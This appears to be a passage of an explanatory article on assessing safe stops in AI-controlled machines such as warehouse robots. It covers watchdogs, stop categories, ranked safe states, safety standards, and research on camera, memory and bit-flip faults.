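# Assessing whether an AI-controlled machine stops safely when something fails

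## What a safe stop is and how safety engineers assess one

A safe stop moves a machine from a dangerous situation to a condition that harms nobody. A broken part, a software crash or a person coming too close may trigger it. Engineers have designed and assessed such stops for decades in presses, cranes and railways. Their discipline is *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, including when parts fail. Its methods still apply to robots, vehicles and medical devices, which AI software increasingly controls, with additions for software that learned its behaviour from data.

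### A crash that does not stop the robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has a wheeled base, an arm that lifts boxes off shelves, several cameras, and a neural network trained to detect people in the images. An onboard computer runs the AI program, which plans each movement and sends commands to the motor drives, which supply current to the motors. The program crashes while the arm is swinging towards a shelf.

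A robot may keep moving when commands stop arriving. A drive has its own small processor, which stores the last command and keeps adjusting the current to carry it out. If that command was a position, the joint halts when it gets there, but a velocity command has no end point, so the joint keeps moving until it hits something or another mechanism stops it.

Hello Robot's *Watchdog on joint velocity* documents this behaviour on Stretch, a commercial wheeled robot with an arm. A short script sets one wheel turning at constant speed, and when the user kills the script, the base keeps driving. The company responded by adding a watchdog, a timer that triggers the stop unless it receives a signal at regular intervals. If the drive goes a second without a new command, it now switches to a safety mode equivalent to pressing the stop button. In that second, a base rolling at 1.5 metres per second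 travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. In the release that introduced the watchdog, the default settings turned it on for the wheels but off for the arm and the lift. If the program had crashed while moving the arm under velocity control, no timer would have stopped the arm unless the owner had changed the setting.

According to Hello Robot's *Robot Parameters*, pressing the stop button sends a hardware pulse to the wheels, arm and lift, but not to the wrist, gripper and head motors. Those motors go limp only when software detects the button press and switches off their torque. If that software has crashed, the button stops only the wheels, arm and lift.

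Stretch is not unusual in this respect. In *How to stop Turblebot under any emergency*, a user of a small TurtleBot3 robot reports that it kept driving after the controlling program ended, until the user switched off its power, and that it occasionally set off again by itself after a restart. prinho (2013) described similar trouble on a forum for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework. The reply was that whoever designs the program receiving the messages decides whether it stops the robot when they cease, which is common and good for safety but not required. For example, ROS documentation lists an automatic stop after a command time-out as a feature of a standard wheel controller.

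Industrial equipment leaves the same choice open, sometimes as a single parameter setting. Beckhoff's *Safe state in the event of a bus error (watchdog)* covers an output module that can either switch to a preset value or keep its current output when it loses the network connection. Beckhoff's *General notes for setting the watchdog* warns that setting the time to zero disables the watchdog, so outputs do not go to a safe state when communication breaks. An assessor who is told only that "the AI shuts down on error" therefore doesn't yet know what the arm will do.

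### Faults, hazards and safe states

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in a part. A *failure* is the loss of a function that may result from a fault. The programming error behind the crash was a fault from the day someone wrote it, but the failure happened later, when the program stopped planning. A worn brake on the robot's lift is also a fault, and it can have no visible effect for months until the brake is needed.

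A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here an arm moving where a person could be. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes it as a state or event that contains most, but not necessarily all, of the causes of an accident. The moving arm injures nobody until somebody steps into its path, so a robot can work for a year without an accident and still be unsafe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot reaching for an object at an outdated position, which becomes dangerous only when a hand enters the workspace. It concludes that task success alone does not establish safety.

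A *safety function* is a function whose loss would raise the risk of harm. For a warehouse machine, stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, but picking the right box is not, even though it matters to the business.

The *safe state* is a condition of the whole machine in which the risk to people is acceptably low, and which the machine can maintain. The forum page *What is Safe state?* quotes a shorter but nearly circular definition from the process industries, "state of the process when safety is achieved". More usefully, it adds that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and that others must pass through several intermediate states before reaching a safe one.

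That difference separates two kinds of machine. A *fail-passive* machine has a safe state that needs no energy or computation, so cutting the power is enough. Pilz, a German manufacturer of safety controls, describes this as the normal case in functional safety, where the control system removes energy and all hazardous movements stop. A *fail-operational* machine must keep performing some function after a fault to stay safe, as a car in moving traffic must keep steering. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) reviewed how researchers used such terms and found that they disagreed. It also found no established normative definitions.

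A machine can also have some parts that are fail-passive and others that are not. The warehouse robot's wheels are fail-passive on a level floor, but its lift may not be. According to Hello Robot's documentation for Stretch, a steady motor current holds that robot's lift up even after someone has pressed the stop button, and the lift drifts downward if the current is too low.

### Three kinds of fault

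The crash in the example came from a software error. The robot might have looked much the same from outside if a cable had broken instead, or if the network had failed to detect a worker, but the assessor would need different evidence in each case.

*Random hardware failures* happen as parts degrade, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a solder joint cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many identical parts is fairly stable, so engineers can use it in calculations. They can also add a second channel, which will probably not fail in the same hour as the first.

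*Systematic faults* are faults in the design, software or procedures that cause a failure every time the right conditions occur. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the general standard IEC 61508, lists wrong specifications, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and poor maintenance among the causes (IEC, 2022). Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, but had to pay more attention to systematic ones as systems became more complex. The IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which traced the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. Well over half of the problems were therefore present before the equipment entered service. Later changes accounted for another 20%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery,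 but it is a good reason not to treat a low hardware failure rate as proof that a machine will stop safely.

The last kind is an *AI component that errs although nothing is broken*. The camera and computer work and the software runs as intended, but the network does not detect a worker crouching in dim light. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), which describes a robot cell in a factory, identifies the risk that robots relying on AI may act unexpectedly on inputs unlike their training data, particularly in changing or badly lit surroundings. The team widened the training data and added a check that flags low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands. This check does not catch wrong predictions made with high confidence.

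The car industry treats this problem separately, although it could be classed as a systematic fault because a wrong specification already appears on IEC's list. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes these from the system failures that ISO 26262 covers. The distinction matters in practice because a second computer running a copy of the same network protects against a broken computer, but both copies will probably fail to detect the same crouching worker.

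### Detection, decision, reaction

Any stop relies on three parts working in sequence, which the IEC calls a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia describes a typical case in which a sensor detects overspeed, programmable electronics evaluate the signal, and actuators put the machine into a safe state, for instance by removing power from the motor. Because the electronics can fail too, the design includes a diagnostic device with its own secondary switch-off.

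The warehouse robot needs at least two of these chains, one to protect a person who walks up to it while it is working normally and another to protect people if its AI program stops working.

| Link | A person comes near | The AI program crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Cameras and the learned person detector | Watchdog registers that commands have ceased |
| Decision | Controller compares the person's position with a stop zone | Timer runs out and demands a stop |
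| Reaction | Drives brake the wheels and arm; a brake holds the lift | The same drives and brakes, without any command from the AI program |

One factory has used a system close to the first chain. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates from three-dimensional sensor data how much of the space around a workstation is occupied. If more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, is occupied, the robot slows to 70% of its nominal speed. The system intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload material. The paper still presents it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. That is appropriate, because a record of successful interventions does not show how often the network would miss someone.

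The second chain is useful only if it still works after the crash. The assembly cell described above has an emergency-stop circuit, run by a separate industrial controller, that halts all motion whatever the AI is doing. Detecting the failure can be the slowest step. According to Mecademic's *ConnectionWatchdog*, the default supervision on one small robot arm takes from a few milliseconds to several seconds to detect a lost connection, so the manufacturer offers an optional watchdog that also detects a frozen program. The machine's reaction can also vary. Machinery engineers distinguish three *stop categories*: the machine cuts power at once, brakes and then cuts power, or brakes and keeps power on.

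### What SIL and PL express

A stop must be more dependable when its failure could cause more harm. A robot that could crush a chest, for example, needs more assurance than one that could bruise a hand. Engineers use two scales to express how dependable a stop must be. The *safety integrity level* (SIL) runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and the *performance level* (PL) runs from a to e, with e the most demanding. Roughly, both limit how often a safety function may fail when people need it.

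IEC illustrates the idea with a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, which falls within SIL 1, lengthens that interval to about 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe. The SIL is also separate from the description of what the function does. In another IEC example, the functional requirement is that a valve open within 2 seconds when a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must also meet SIL 2. A valve that very reliably opens after 5 seconds fails the functional requirement.

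Both scales apply to a whole safety function. A scanner sold as "SIL 2" is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, but the level of the robot's stop also depends on everything else in the chain. Likewise, a person detector's excellent test score does not by itself determine the level of the stop.

### The main standards

Several of the main standards are under revision. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, which will clarify how AI fits into the standard's scope, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains current until then. For road vehicles, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft revision of ISO 26262's Part 8 on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), and a revision of ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July, according to its ISO (2026) entry. PMDA, the Japanese regulator, expects the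 fourth edition of the medical series IEC 60601 in 2029.

| Standard | Field | Edition in force, December 2026 | What it requires of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General | Second, 2010 | Derive the stop's task from a hazard analysis and its SIL from a risk assessment, then control errors over the whole life of the system |
| ISO 13849-1 | Machinery | Fourth, 2023 | Show that each stop function reaches its required PL, whether the technology is electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical |
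| IEC 62061 | Machinery | 2.2, March 2026 | Do the same on the SIL scale |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Second, 2018 | Control hazards from malfunctioning electronics; performance without a malfunction is out of scope |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | First, 2022 | Avoid unreasonable risk from gaps in specification or performance, even when nothing has failed |
| IEC 60601-1 | Medical electrical equipment | 3.2, 2020 | Keep physical hazards acceptable in normal use and after a single fault, and preserve any clinical function whose loss would itself be an unacceptable risk |

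The medical row differs from the others because engineers cannot assume that switching off a device with such a clinical function is safe. *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards* (In Compliance Magazine) explains the term for this function, *essential performance*.

None of the six is specific to AI or to warehouse robots, though newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles supplement them on AI. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) is based mostly on stationary factory machines but doesn't exclude mobile ones, and standards for particular machine types take precedence over it where they exist. The United States has such a series for industrial mobile robots. Its last part, which covers the duties of companies that use the robots, appeared in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

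### The steps of an assessment

ISO 13849-1 sets out an order of work for machinery that also suits other fields, with different terms. The assessor starts with the whole machine and lists its hazards, including those that arise during maintenance and restart. The designer then removes as many hazards as possible through the design itself, for instance by making an arm slower or lighter. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, treats this inherent safety as more important than any added function. For each remaining hazard that depends on a control system, the team specifies a safety function: what triggers it, which safe state it must reach, how fast, and what happens when power fails and returns. Next, the team sets the required SIL or PL from the severity and likelihood of harm, and divides the function into subsystems, from the sensor to the elements that switch the power.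 Once a design exists, the assessor estimates the level it achieves from the reliability of the parts, the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own checks detect, and the chance that one event disables two channels. The assessor examines the software separately, because failure rates do not cover programming errors. The assessor then compares the achieved level with the required one, validates the result by analysis and by tests on the machine, and records the evidence along with the instructions that users need. After any later change, including retraining a person detector, the team returns to the earliest step that the change affects.

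## Choosing the safe state for each machine and situation

Which of the three stop categories leaves people safe depends on how the machine is built, what it is holding and where it stands.

### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories 0, 1 and 2. IEC 61800-5-2 defines the functions that carry out these stops inside a motor drive. A 2018 guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, pairs the two. An amendment to the European edition of IEC 60204-1 reached national standards bodies in April 2026 and made few substantive changes, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance firm.

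| Category | Power to the motors | Drive function | Condition at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Motor can turn freely unless a brake holds it |
| 1 | On while braking, then off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Motor can turn freely unless a brake holds it |
| 2 | On while braking and afterwards | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Motor holds its position under power |

STO stops the drive from powering the motor but doesn't brake it, so a spinning motor coasts, and nothing monitors where it ends up. A stationary motor can also jerk briefly if the drive's power electronics fail. DGUV warns that the jerk is enough to injure the fingers of someone clamping a milling tool by hand.

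SS1 comes in several versions. The timed version commands the drive to brake and applies STO after a fixed delay. Nothing checks the braking during that delay, so a faulty drive could fail to brake, or could even accelerate. The monitored version compares the motor's actual deceleration with a set ramp and applies STO as soon as the motor deviates from it. For a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and can break loose when unbalanced, DGUV considers the monitored version essential.

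SS2 ends in a *safe operating stop*, in which the motor resists outside forces while a monitor checks that it stays within a set distance of where it stopped. This suits an operator who needs to measure a workpiece without losing the machine's position. If the motor moves too far, the monitor applies STO, so a failed category 2 stop becomes a category 0 stop, as does a failed SS1. DGUV points out that apart from STO, these functions generally only monitor, while a single channel drives the motor. When that channel fails, the drive can usually only cut the torque and let the motor coast.

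An assessor can't tell from a stop's name alone what the machine will do. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as either SS1 or SS2, although DGUV pairs SS1 with category 1. The assessor needs the manual for that specific robot and a test of whether the power stays on.

### Which categories an emergency stop may use

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, allows a category 0 or category 1 stop and leaves the choice to the risk assessment. Coasting can take much longer than braking, so a heavy roller may need category 1, which brakes the machine before cutting power. A light mechanism with a lot of friction may stop soonest under category 0, which cuts power immediately.

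Category 2 would leave the motors energised, and the case against that is fairly clear. Someone who presses the button often doesn't know what has failed, and if the fault is in the drive, a powered standstill relies on the faulty part. Both permitted categories end without drive power, however, so DGUV calls mechanical brakes indispensable on any axis that gravity can pull down.

A protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically, allows more options than an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a commercial arm whose emergency stop can use STO or SS1, with SS1 as the default, and whose protective stop can also use SS2.

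ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop button without first thinking about the consequences. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand what a stop does in every situation, including those where an abrupt stop would hurt somebody. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Three questions about a proposed safe state

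An assessor can test any proposed safe state by asking:

1. Does the state persist without energy or computation?
2. Is it safe in every operating mode and every place where the machine may be?
3. Is the way into it safe as well?

Persistence matters because power cuts are ordinary events. DGUV treats a supply failure as something the design must expect, not as a fault. Some drives feed their control electronics from an internal energy store, which the braking motor can partly recharge, so they can often still brake to a standstill when the supply fails. If the electronics run from the mains instead, the motor coasts and a load hanging from it drops, even if the drive offers SS1 and SS2. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to Cristal Standards (2025), requires that no moving part or held piece falls because power or a network connection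 is lost or restored.

Whether a state is safe also depends on where the machine is and which mode it is operating in. A warehouse robot can stop safely in an aisle, but on a ramp it may roll, and in front of a fire exit it blocks an escape route. The regulation requires self-propelled machinery to slow, stop and stay put under every load and on every gradient and type of ground that its maker allows. It also exempts travel from its general rules on stopping, so the robot's wheels and arm have to meet different requirements. During maintenance, the lift needs more than motor current to hold it up, because a technician may have a hand under it.

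Moving a machine into a safe state can be more dangerous than keeping it there. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second with a box raised high. Treated as a rigid body, it starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds *g* × *d* / *h*, where *g* is gravitational acceleration, *d* is the horizontal distance from the centre of gravity to the front wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of gravity. With *d* at 0.25 metres and *h* at 1 metre, the limit is about 2.5 metres per second squared. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the robot in 38 centimetres if it stayed upright, but it would begin to tip. Braking at 2 takes 56 centimetres and stays below the limit. Lowering the lift until *h* is 0.5 metres doubles the limit. The assessor can therefore ask for a lower speed whenever the lift is up, which reduces the hazard before any safety function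 has to act.

The table applies the questions to seven machines.

| Machine | Hazard of continuing | Hazard of stopping | Does the stopped state persist unaided? | Safe in every mode and place? | Is the way in safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with brakes | Strikes or crushes someone | Pins someone against a fixture | Yes, if springs apply the brakes | Not while it traps a person | Yes, if people are beyond its stopping distance |
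| Arm holding a heavy load | Swings the load into someone | Drops the load | Only if brakes and gripper both hold without power | Not with a person under the load | Only if braking doesn't shake the load loose |
| Walking biped | Walks into someone | Falls on someone | Not while standing; yes once it lies on the floor | Not on stairs or in a crowd | Only with a controlled descent |
| Car on a motorway | Leaves its lane or hits another vehicle | Another vehicle hits it from behind | Yes, with the parking brake on | Not in a live lane | Only while it can steer and brake |
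| Multirotor drone | Flies into people or aircraft | Falls out of the air | Only on the ground | Not over water or a road | Only with enough power to land |
| Insulin pump | Overdose and low blood sugar | High blood sugar as the missing insulin takes effect | The pump stays off, but the patient's condition worsens | Only for a limited time | Only if the patient notices and can respond |
| Ventilator | Wrong pressure or volume injures the lungs | A dependent patient stops receiving breaths | No | Not for a patient who can't breathe unaided | Only if other ventilation takes over at once |

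The pump shows why assessing a machine by itself can mislead. Once switched off, it can stay off indefinitely without energy, so it would pass the persistence test if the assessor forgot the person attached to it.

The biped fails for a different reason. None of the standard stops brings it safely to rest. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics argues that a category 0 stop takes away a walking humanoid's ability to catch itself, and that the fall may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. Braking the joints doesn't solve this. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, a humanoid whose joints suddenly lock topples uncontrollably, like a standing pendulum. A biped therefore has to use its motors to get down to the floor before they can be switched off.

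Bivans, whose company sells robot safety systems, concludes more broadly that robots should judge the context and slow down, reroute or pause before resorting to a full stop. The physics supports him for machines that balance. It is weaker support for context-dependent safety in general, because every added response is another function that can fail and someone has to assess. A full stop is easier to defend for a fixed arm with good brakes.

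### Ranking the safe states

The state that is best for people often needs the most equipment to reach. A car is safer on the hard shoulder than in a live lane, but reaching the shoulder takes steering, braking and some information about the road. (In the law on automated vehicles, the stopped state is called a *minimal risk condition*.) If the designer names only the best state, nobody has decided what the machine should do when the equipment for reaching it is broken. Naming only the state that is easiest to reach exposes people to its dangers even when a minor fault leaves time to reach a better one.

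A ranked list deals with both problems. It gives the states in order of preference, the equipment each one needs, and the condition on which the machine drops to the next. For the warehouse robot, with a box in its gripper and spring-applied brakes on the wheels, arm and lift, the list might look like this:

| Rank | Safe state | What must still work | Drop to the next when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box on a shelf, arm folded, robot in a marked bay, drive power off | AI planner, person detection, drives, battery | The planner crashes, person detection fails, or the robot hasn't reached the bay within a set time |
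| 2 | Stopped where it is, with the drives holding position (SS2) | Drives, standstill monitor, battery | A joint drifts, a drive reports a fault, the battery runs low, or a time limit expires |
| 3 | Stopped after controlled braking, brakes closed, drive power off (SS1) | Drives until standstill; afterwards only brakes and gripper | The monitor finds that the robot is not slowing as it should, or power fails |
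| 4 | Power cut at once, brakes closing on moving parts (STO) | Brakes and gripper | There is no lower state |

When the robot gets a low battery warning, it heads to the bay. If the AI program crashes, the robot can't do that, so it immediately holds still under power. It also holds still under power if a person steps into its path while everything is working. If someone presses the emergency stop, the robot skips the powered hold and goes to rank 3, or to rank 4 if controlled braking fails.

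Each drop needs a trigger that still works after the fault. A crashed AI program cannot detect its own crash, and a drive that can no longer brake may not report the failure. The time limits catch some of what the other triggers miss, such as a robot that keeps heading for the bay but never reaches that safe state.

The last state also needs close scrutiny, because brakes that close at full force on moving wheels may exceed the tipping limit worked out above, and the designer can't count on software to soften them. If the calculations show that the robot would tip over, it needs a wider base, a lower top speed when the lift is raised, or a gentler brake with a longer stopping distance.

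Then there is the box. If it weighs 10 kilograms and hangs 1.5 metres above the floor, it lands at about 5.4 metres per second with some 147 joules of energy, so it matters what the gripper does when its power goes:

- Motor-driven fingers may lose their grip if the motor goes limp, as Stretch's gripper motor does after a stop.
- A suction cup holds only while the vacuum lasts. A reservoir and a non-return valve buy some time, which makes ranks 3 and 4 temporary.
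- Fingers that a spring closes need no power, but they will grip a trapped hand as firmly as a box.

For the suction gripper, the designer could add a state between ranks 2 and 3 in which the robot lowers the box to the floor before it cuts the power. That would only be safe if a working sensor showed that nobody was underneath. Alternatively, the gripper could keep its own supply when the drives lose theirs. ISO 13850 allows for this, noting that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically, may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

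### Keeping the machine stopped

A machine that stops correctly can still start again at the wrong moment. A TurtleBot3 owner saw this happen when the robot set off by itself after a restart. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for stopping, holding position, monitoring a standstill, and restart and reset. An assessor can likewise treat staying stopped as a separate requirement with its own tests.

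A stopped machine can slowly drift out of position. The Machinery Regulation requires the design to prevent any drift after a part has stopped, or to keep it harmless. A lift that sinks a few millimetres onto an empty deck would probably meet this requirement, but one that sinks towards a technician's hand would not. If a machine stays energised after an operational stop, the regulation also requires it to monitor and maintain the standstill.

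ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to *latch*, meaning that the stop command stays in force until a person deliberately resets it by hand. Until then, no start command takes effect on the stopped operations. The reset only permits a restart, which requires a separate action. DGUV adds that the reset must be possible only where the person gave the stop command, so that whoever resets it can check whether the area is clear.

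In the warehouse robot, the latch has to be outside the AI computer. A crashed program may reboot by itself and send new commands within seconds, and a drive that kept its last velocity command may act on it when power returns. The assessor can test this by restarting the computer, the drives and the whole robot in turn while the stop is active, and checking that nothing moves.

Protective stops can follow a looser rule. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention, provided this creates no hazardous situation. A robot that waits for a worker to cross the aisle and then continues could meet that condition, depending on its sensors. Its cameras may not detect a worker who is still there but kneeling behind a shelf. After a crash, a failed brake or a lost sensor, an empty aisle does not justify an automatic restart, because it is no evidence that the fault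 has gone.

Doosan Robotics offers an intermediate option, in which a user can push the arm to make it resume after a protective stop. This works only if the owner has enabled the feature and the tool is inside a defined collaborative zone. It is convenient for someone working beside the arm all day, but an assessor would want to know whether an accidental bump would also make the arm resume.

### Moving the machine and freeing a person

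A brake that keeps a robot arm from hitting one person can also keep the arm pressed against someone it has trapped. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair the release of trapped people, and the Machinery Regulation requires instructions for their "immediate and gentle rescue". ISO's robot standard also has a clause on moving the robot without drive power.

Someone must be able to open the warehouse robot's gripper and release its arm brakes by hand when the battery is flat and the computer isn't working. The lift needs a separate release, because freeing every brake at once would drop the lift and its load onto the person below. The instructions should say what to support first. People also need a way to roll the robot clear when it blocks an exit, and the wheel brakes must close again afterwards if the robot is on a slope.

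The regulation lets a remote supervisor stop autonomous mobile machinery, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be operational. A robot that has lost its person detection may therefore have to wait for somebody on site.

Repairs require more than any of these stops. Dangerous voltage can remain at the motor terminals after STO, so DGUV rules out using the emergency stop to isolate equipment for electrical work. A technician needs a separate isolator, which must be lockable wherever reconnection could endanger someone, and a way to discharge stored energy. In the warehouse robot, this energy includes the electrical charge in the drives and the potential energy of the raised lift.

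## Why the sensors, actuators and computers must be assessed with the AI

Every safe state on the warehouse robot's list depends on drives, brakes, a gripper or a battery, while the AI planner appears only in the top row. Developers nevertheless often evaluate an AI model by itself, scoring its outputs on recorded images or simulated tasks. The argument for assessing the whole machine goes like this:

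1. A safe stop is a physical event, in which a moving mass reaches a harmless condition.
2. Whether that happens depends on sensing, computing, power, communication and actuation as well as on the AI model.
3. The same model can stop one body safely and not another.
4. So a verdict on the model alone does not carry over to the machine.

The model outputs numbers, which other parts of the machine have to turn into braking. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (not the survey with the same main title cited earlier), late commands, unreliable observations or degraded actuators can undermine a correct decision by the model. Conversely, a wrong output need not hurt anybody if an independent safeguard blocks it. For example, a robot with a poor person detector can be safe behind a fence whose gate cuts the power when somebody opens it. A good score for the model therefore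 doesn't guarantee a safe stop, and some machines can stop safely without one.

### One fault in each link

The table takes the warehouse robot's hardware link by link, with one typical fault for each.

| Link | Typical fault | Effect on the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image freezes, or dirt covers the lens | The detector keeps reporting an empty aisle, so nothing demands a stop |
| Clock | An old image carries a recent timestamp | The controller places a worker where she was a moment ago and brakes too late |
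| Memory | A stored bit flips | The detector keeps running but may give wrong answers |
| Processor | It overheats and slows down | The decision to stop comes late |
| Power supply | The voltage drops under heavy motor load | The computer restarts, perhaps while the drives still carry out its last command |
| Radio link | The signal disappears | A supervisor's stop command never arrives |
| Brake | The friction lining is worn | The lift sinks after the drives switch off |
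| Contactor (the heavy relay that cuts the motor supply) | Its contacts weld together | The motors keep their power after the command to cut it |

Testing the model on a developer's workstation would reveal none of these faults, because the workstation has its own memory, clock and power supply, and no brakes. Some of the faults also trigger others. In one example from the monograph, an obstruction blocks a joint, and the joint's controller keeps commanding current to reach the target position. Without suitable protection, the motor may overheat and the arm may then lose its support.

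### Frozen cameras and old images

A camera can fail while the AI keeps running normally. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two such faults in simulation, using π0.5 and GR00T, models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One camera watched the scene and another sat on the robot's wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera's image or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began.

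When GR00T controlled the robot and the wrist camera was faulty from the start, the robot completed only 8% of its tasks with a black image and none with a frozen one. Its physical behaviour differed far more between the two faults. At least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82.0% of the episodes with a frozen image, compared with 3.3% with a black one. Under π0.5, contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive time steps in 36% of the episodes with a frozen image and in none with a black one.

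A frozen image is plausible at first, which probably explains part of the difference. For about a second after the image froze, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. After a few seconds, the two directions were unrelated. Blackouts were worse for holding objects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7% of episodes with a black image and 4.0% with a frozen one. In a version trained without readings of the robot's joint positions, drops under blackout rose to 42.7%. The outcome of a camera fault therefore depends partly on the robot's other sensors.

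The team also ran ten trials per condition on a real arm. Every attempt with a wrist-camera fault failed again, but unlike in simulation, the arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when the image froze. The experiments show that a safeguard may have to stop a much faster arm after one camera fault than after another, although they did not measure a protective stop.

An image can also arrive intact but too late. The survey *Physical AI* distinguishes latency, the time from an observation to a finished result, from the age of the observation when the robot acts on it. Many models compute a batch of actions at once, so the later actions rely on older information. If the first action begins 0.15 seconds after the observation and the rest follow at intervals of 0.05 seconds, the tenth action after the first relies on an image 0.65 seconds old. In that time, the warehouse robot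 covers almost a metre at 1.5 metres per second. Commands still reach the drives on schedule, so a watchdog that only checks for commands does not trip. A wrong timestamp hides the delay from any software that would otherwise reject the image.

Public datasets for adverse conditions concentrate on weather and largely leave out faults in hardware, calibration and embedded software, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews research on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The team also released 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data. The paper notes that combining several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. The machine then keeps working, but it may no longer have the backup sensor assumed in the assessment.

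### Hardware faults in the AI's computer

When the hardware running a neural network fails, the program may stop, or it may continue and give wrong answers. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) observed both in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. They aimed a proton beam at a commercial circuit board while it ran a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes. Processing stopped seven times, and recovery ranged from restarting a program to turning the power off and on.

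Twice the network kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer case it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test set contained no birds. Answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program kept running, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A watchdog relying on those signals would have missed the fault. The experiment reloaded the chip on schedule after about 0.9 seconds of wrong answers, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. In a person detector, 0.9 seconds of "nobody there" would let the warehouse robot travel 1.35 metres.

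The beam was far more intense than natural radiation at ground level, and the researchers had spacecraft in mind, so the number of events can't be used to estimate how often they would occur in a warehouse. But the pattern of normal health readings and wrong content could occur wherever a fault corrupts stored data. All nine events began under a wide beam that also hit the separate memory chip and other circuits, and none began under a narrow beam centred on the processor. The wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to assess more than the AI chip, particularly as the memory on this board had no error correction.

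The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit flips and when. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the network behind openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When they picked the bits and the moment at random, the car came too close to the one ahead in 0.5% of simulated drives and never crashed. They then searched for the bits that most distorted the predicted path, and flipped them when traffic made the distortion dangerous. In 400 simulated drives with this method, the car came too close in 42.25%, left its lane in 76% and crashed in 85.5%.

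Those are worst cases. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, and random flips would rarely hit the ones that the search found. For the same reason, a test with random flips would have found almost nothing, so passing one is weak evidence of safety. The team chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit but can only detect two. In the simulation, the car drove on with the corrupted network. For a real machine, the assessor needs to know what the computer does when its memory detects an error that it cannot repair.

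Low supply voltage can also cause bit errors. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected such errors into an AI agent that plays Minecraft, repeating each trial at least 100 times. In this agent, a language model plans the subtasks and a smaller network picks each movement. The planner's success rate collapsed at about 2 wrong bits in 100 million, whereas the movement network coped until about 1 in 10,000. The researchers explain that one bad plan misdirects a long series of movements, while the next decision can correct a bad movement. An assessor would therefore learn little about the planner from testing the movement network at low voltage. The movement network's tolerance may also not help when a robot is about to hit somebody, because there may be no time for another decision.

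Both experiments simplify hardware faults to flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the circuits of a production-class graphics processor. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. A network that tolerates random single flips may therefore still fail on a faulty chip.

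### The same model on a different body

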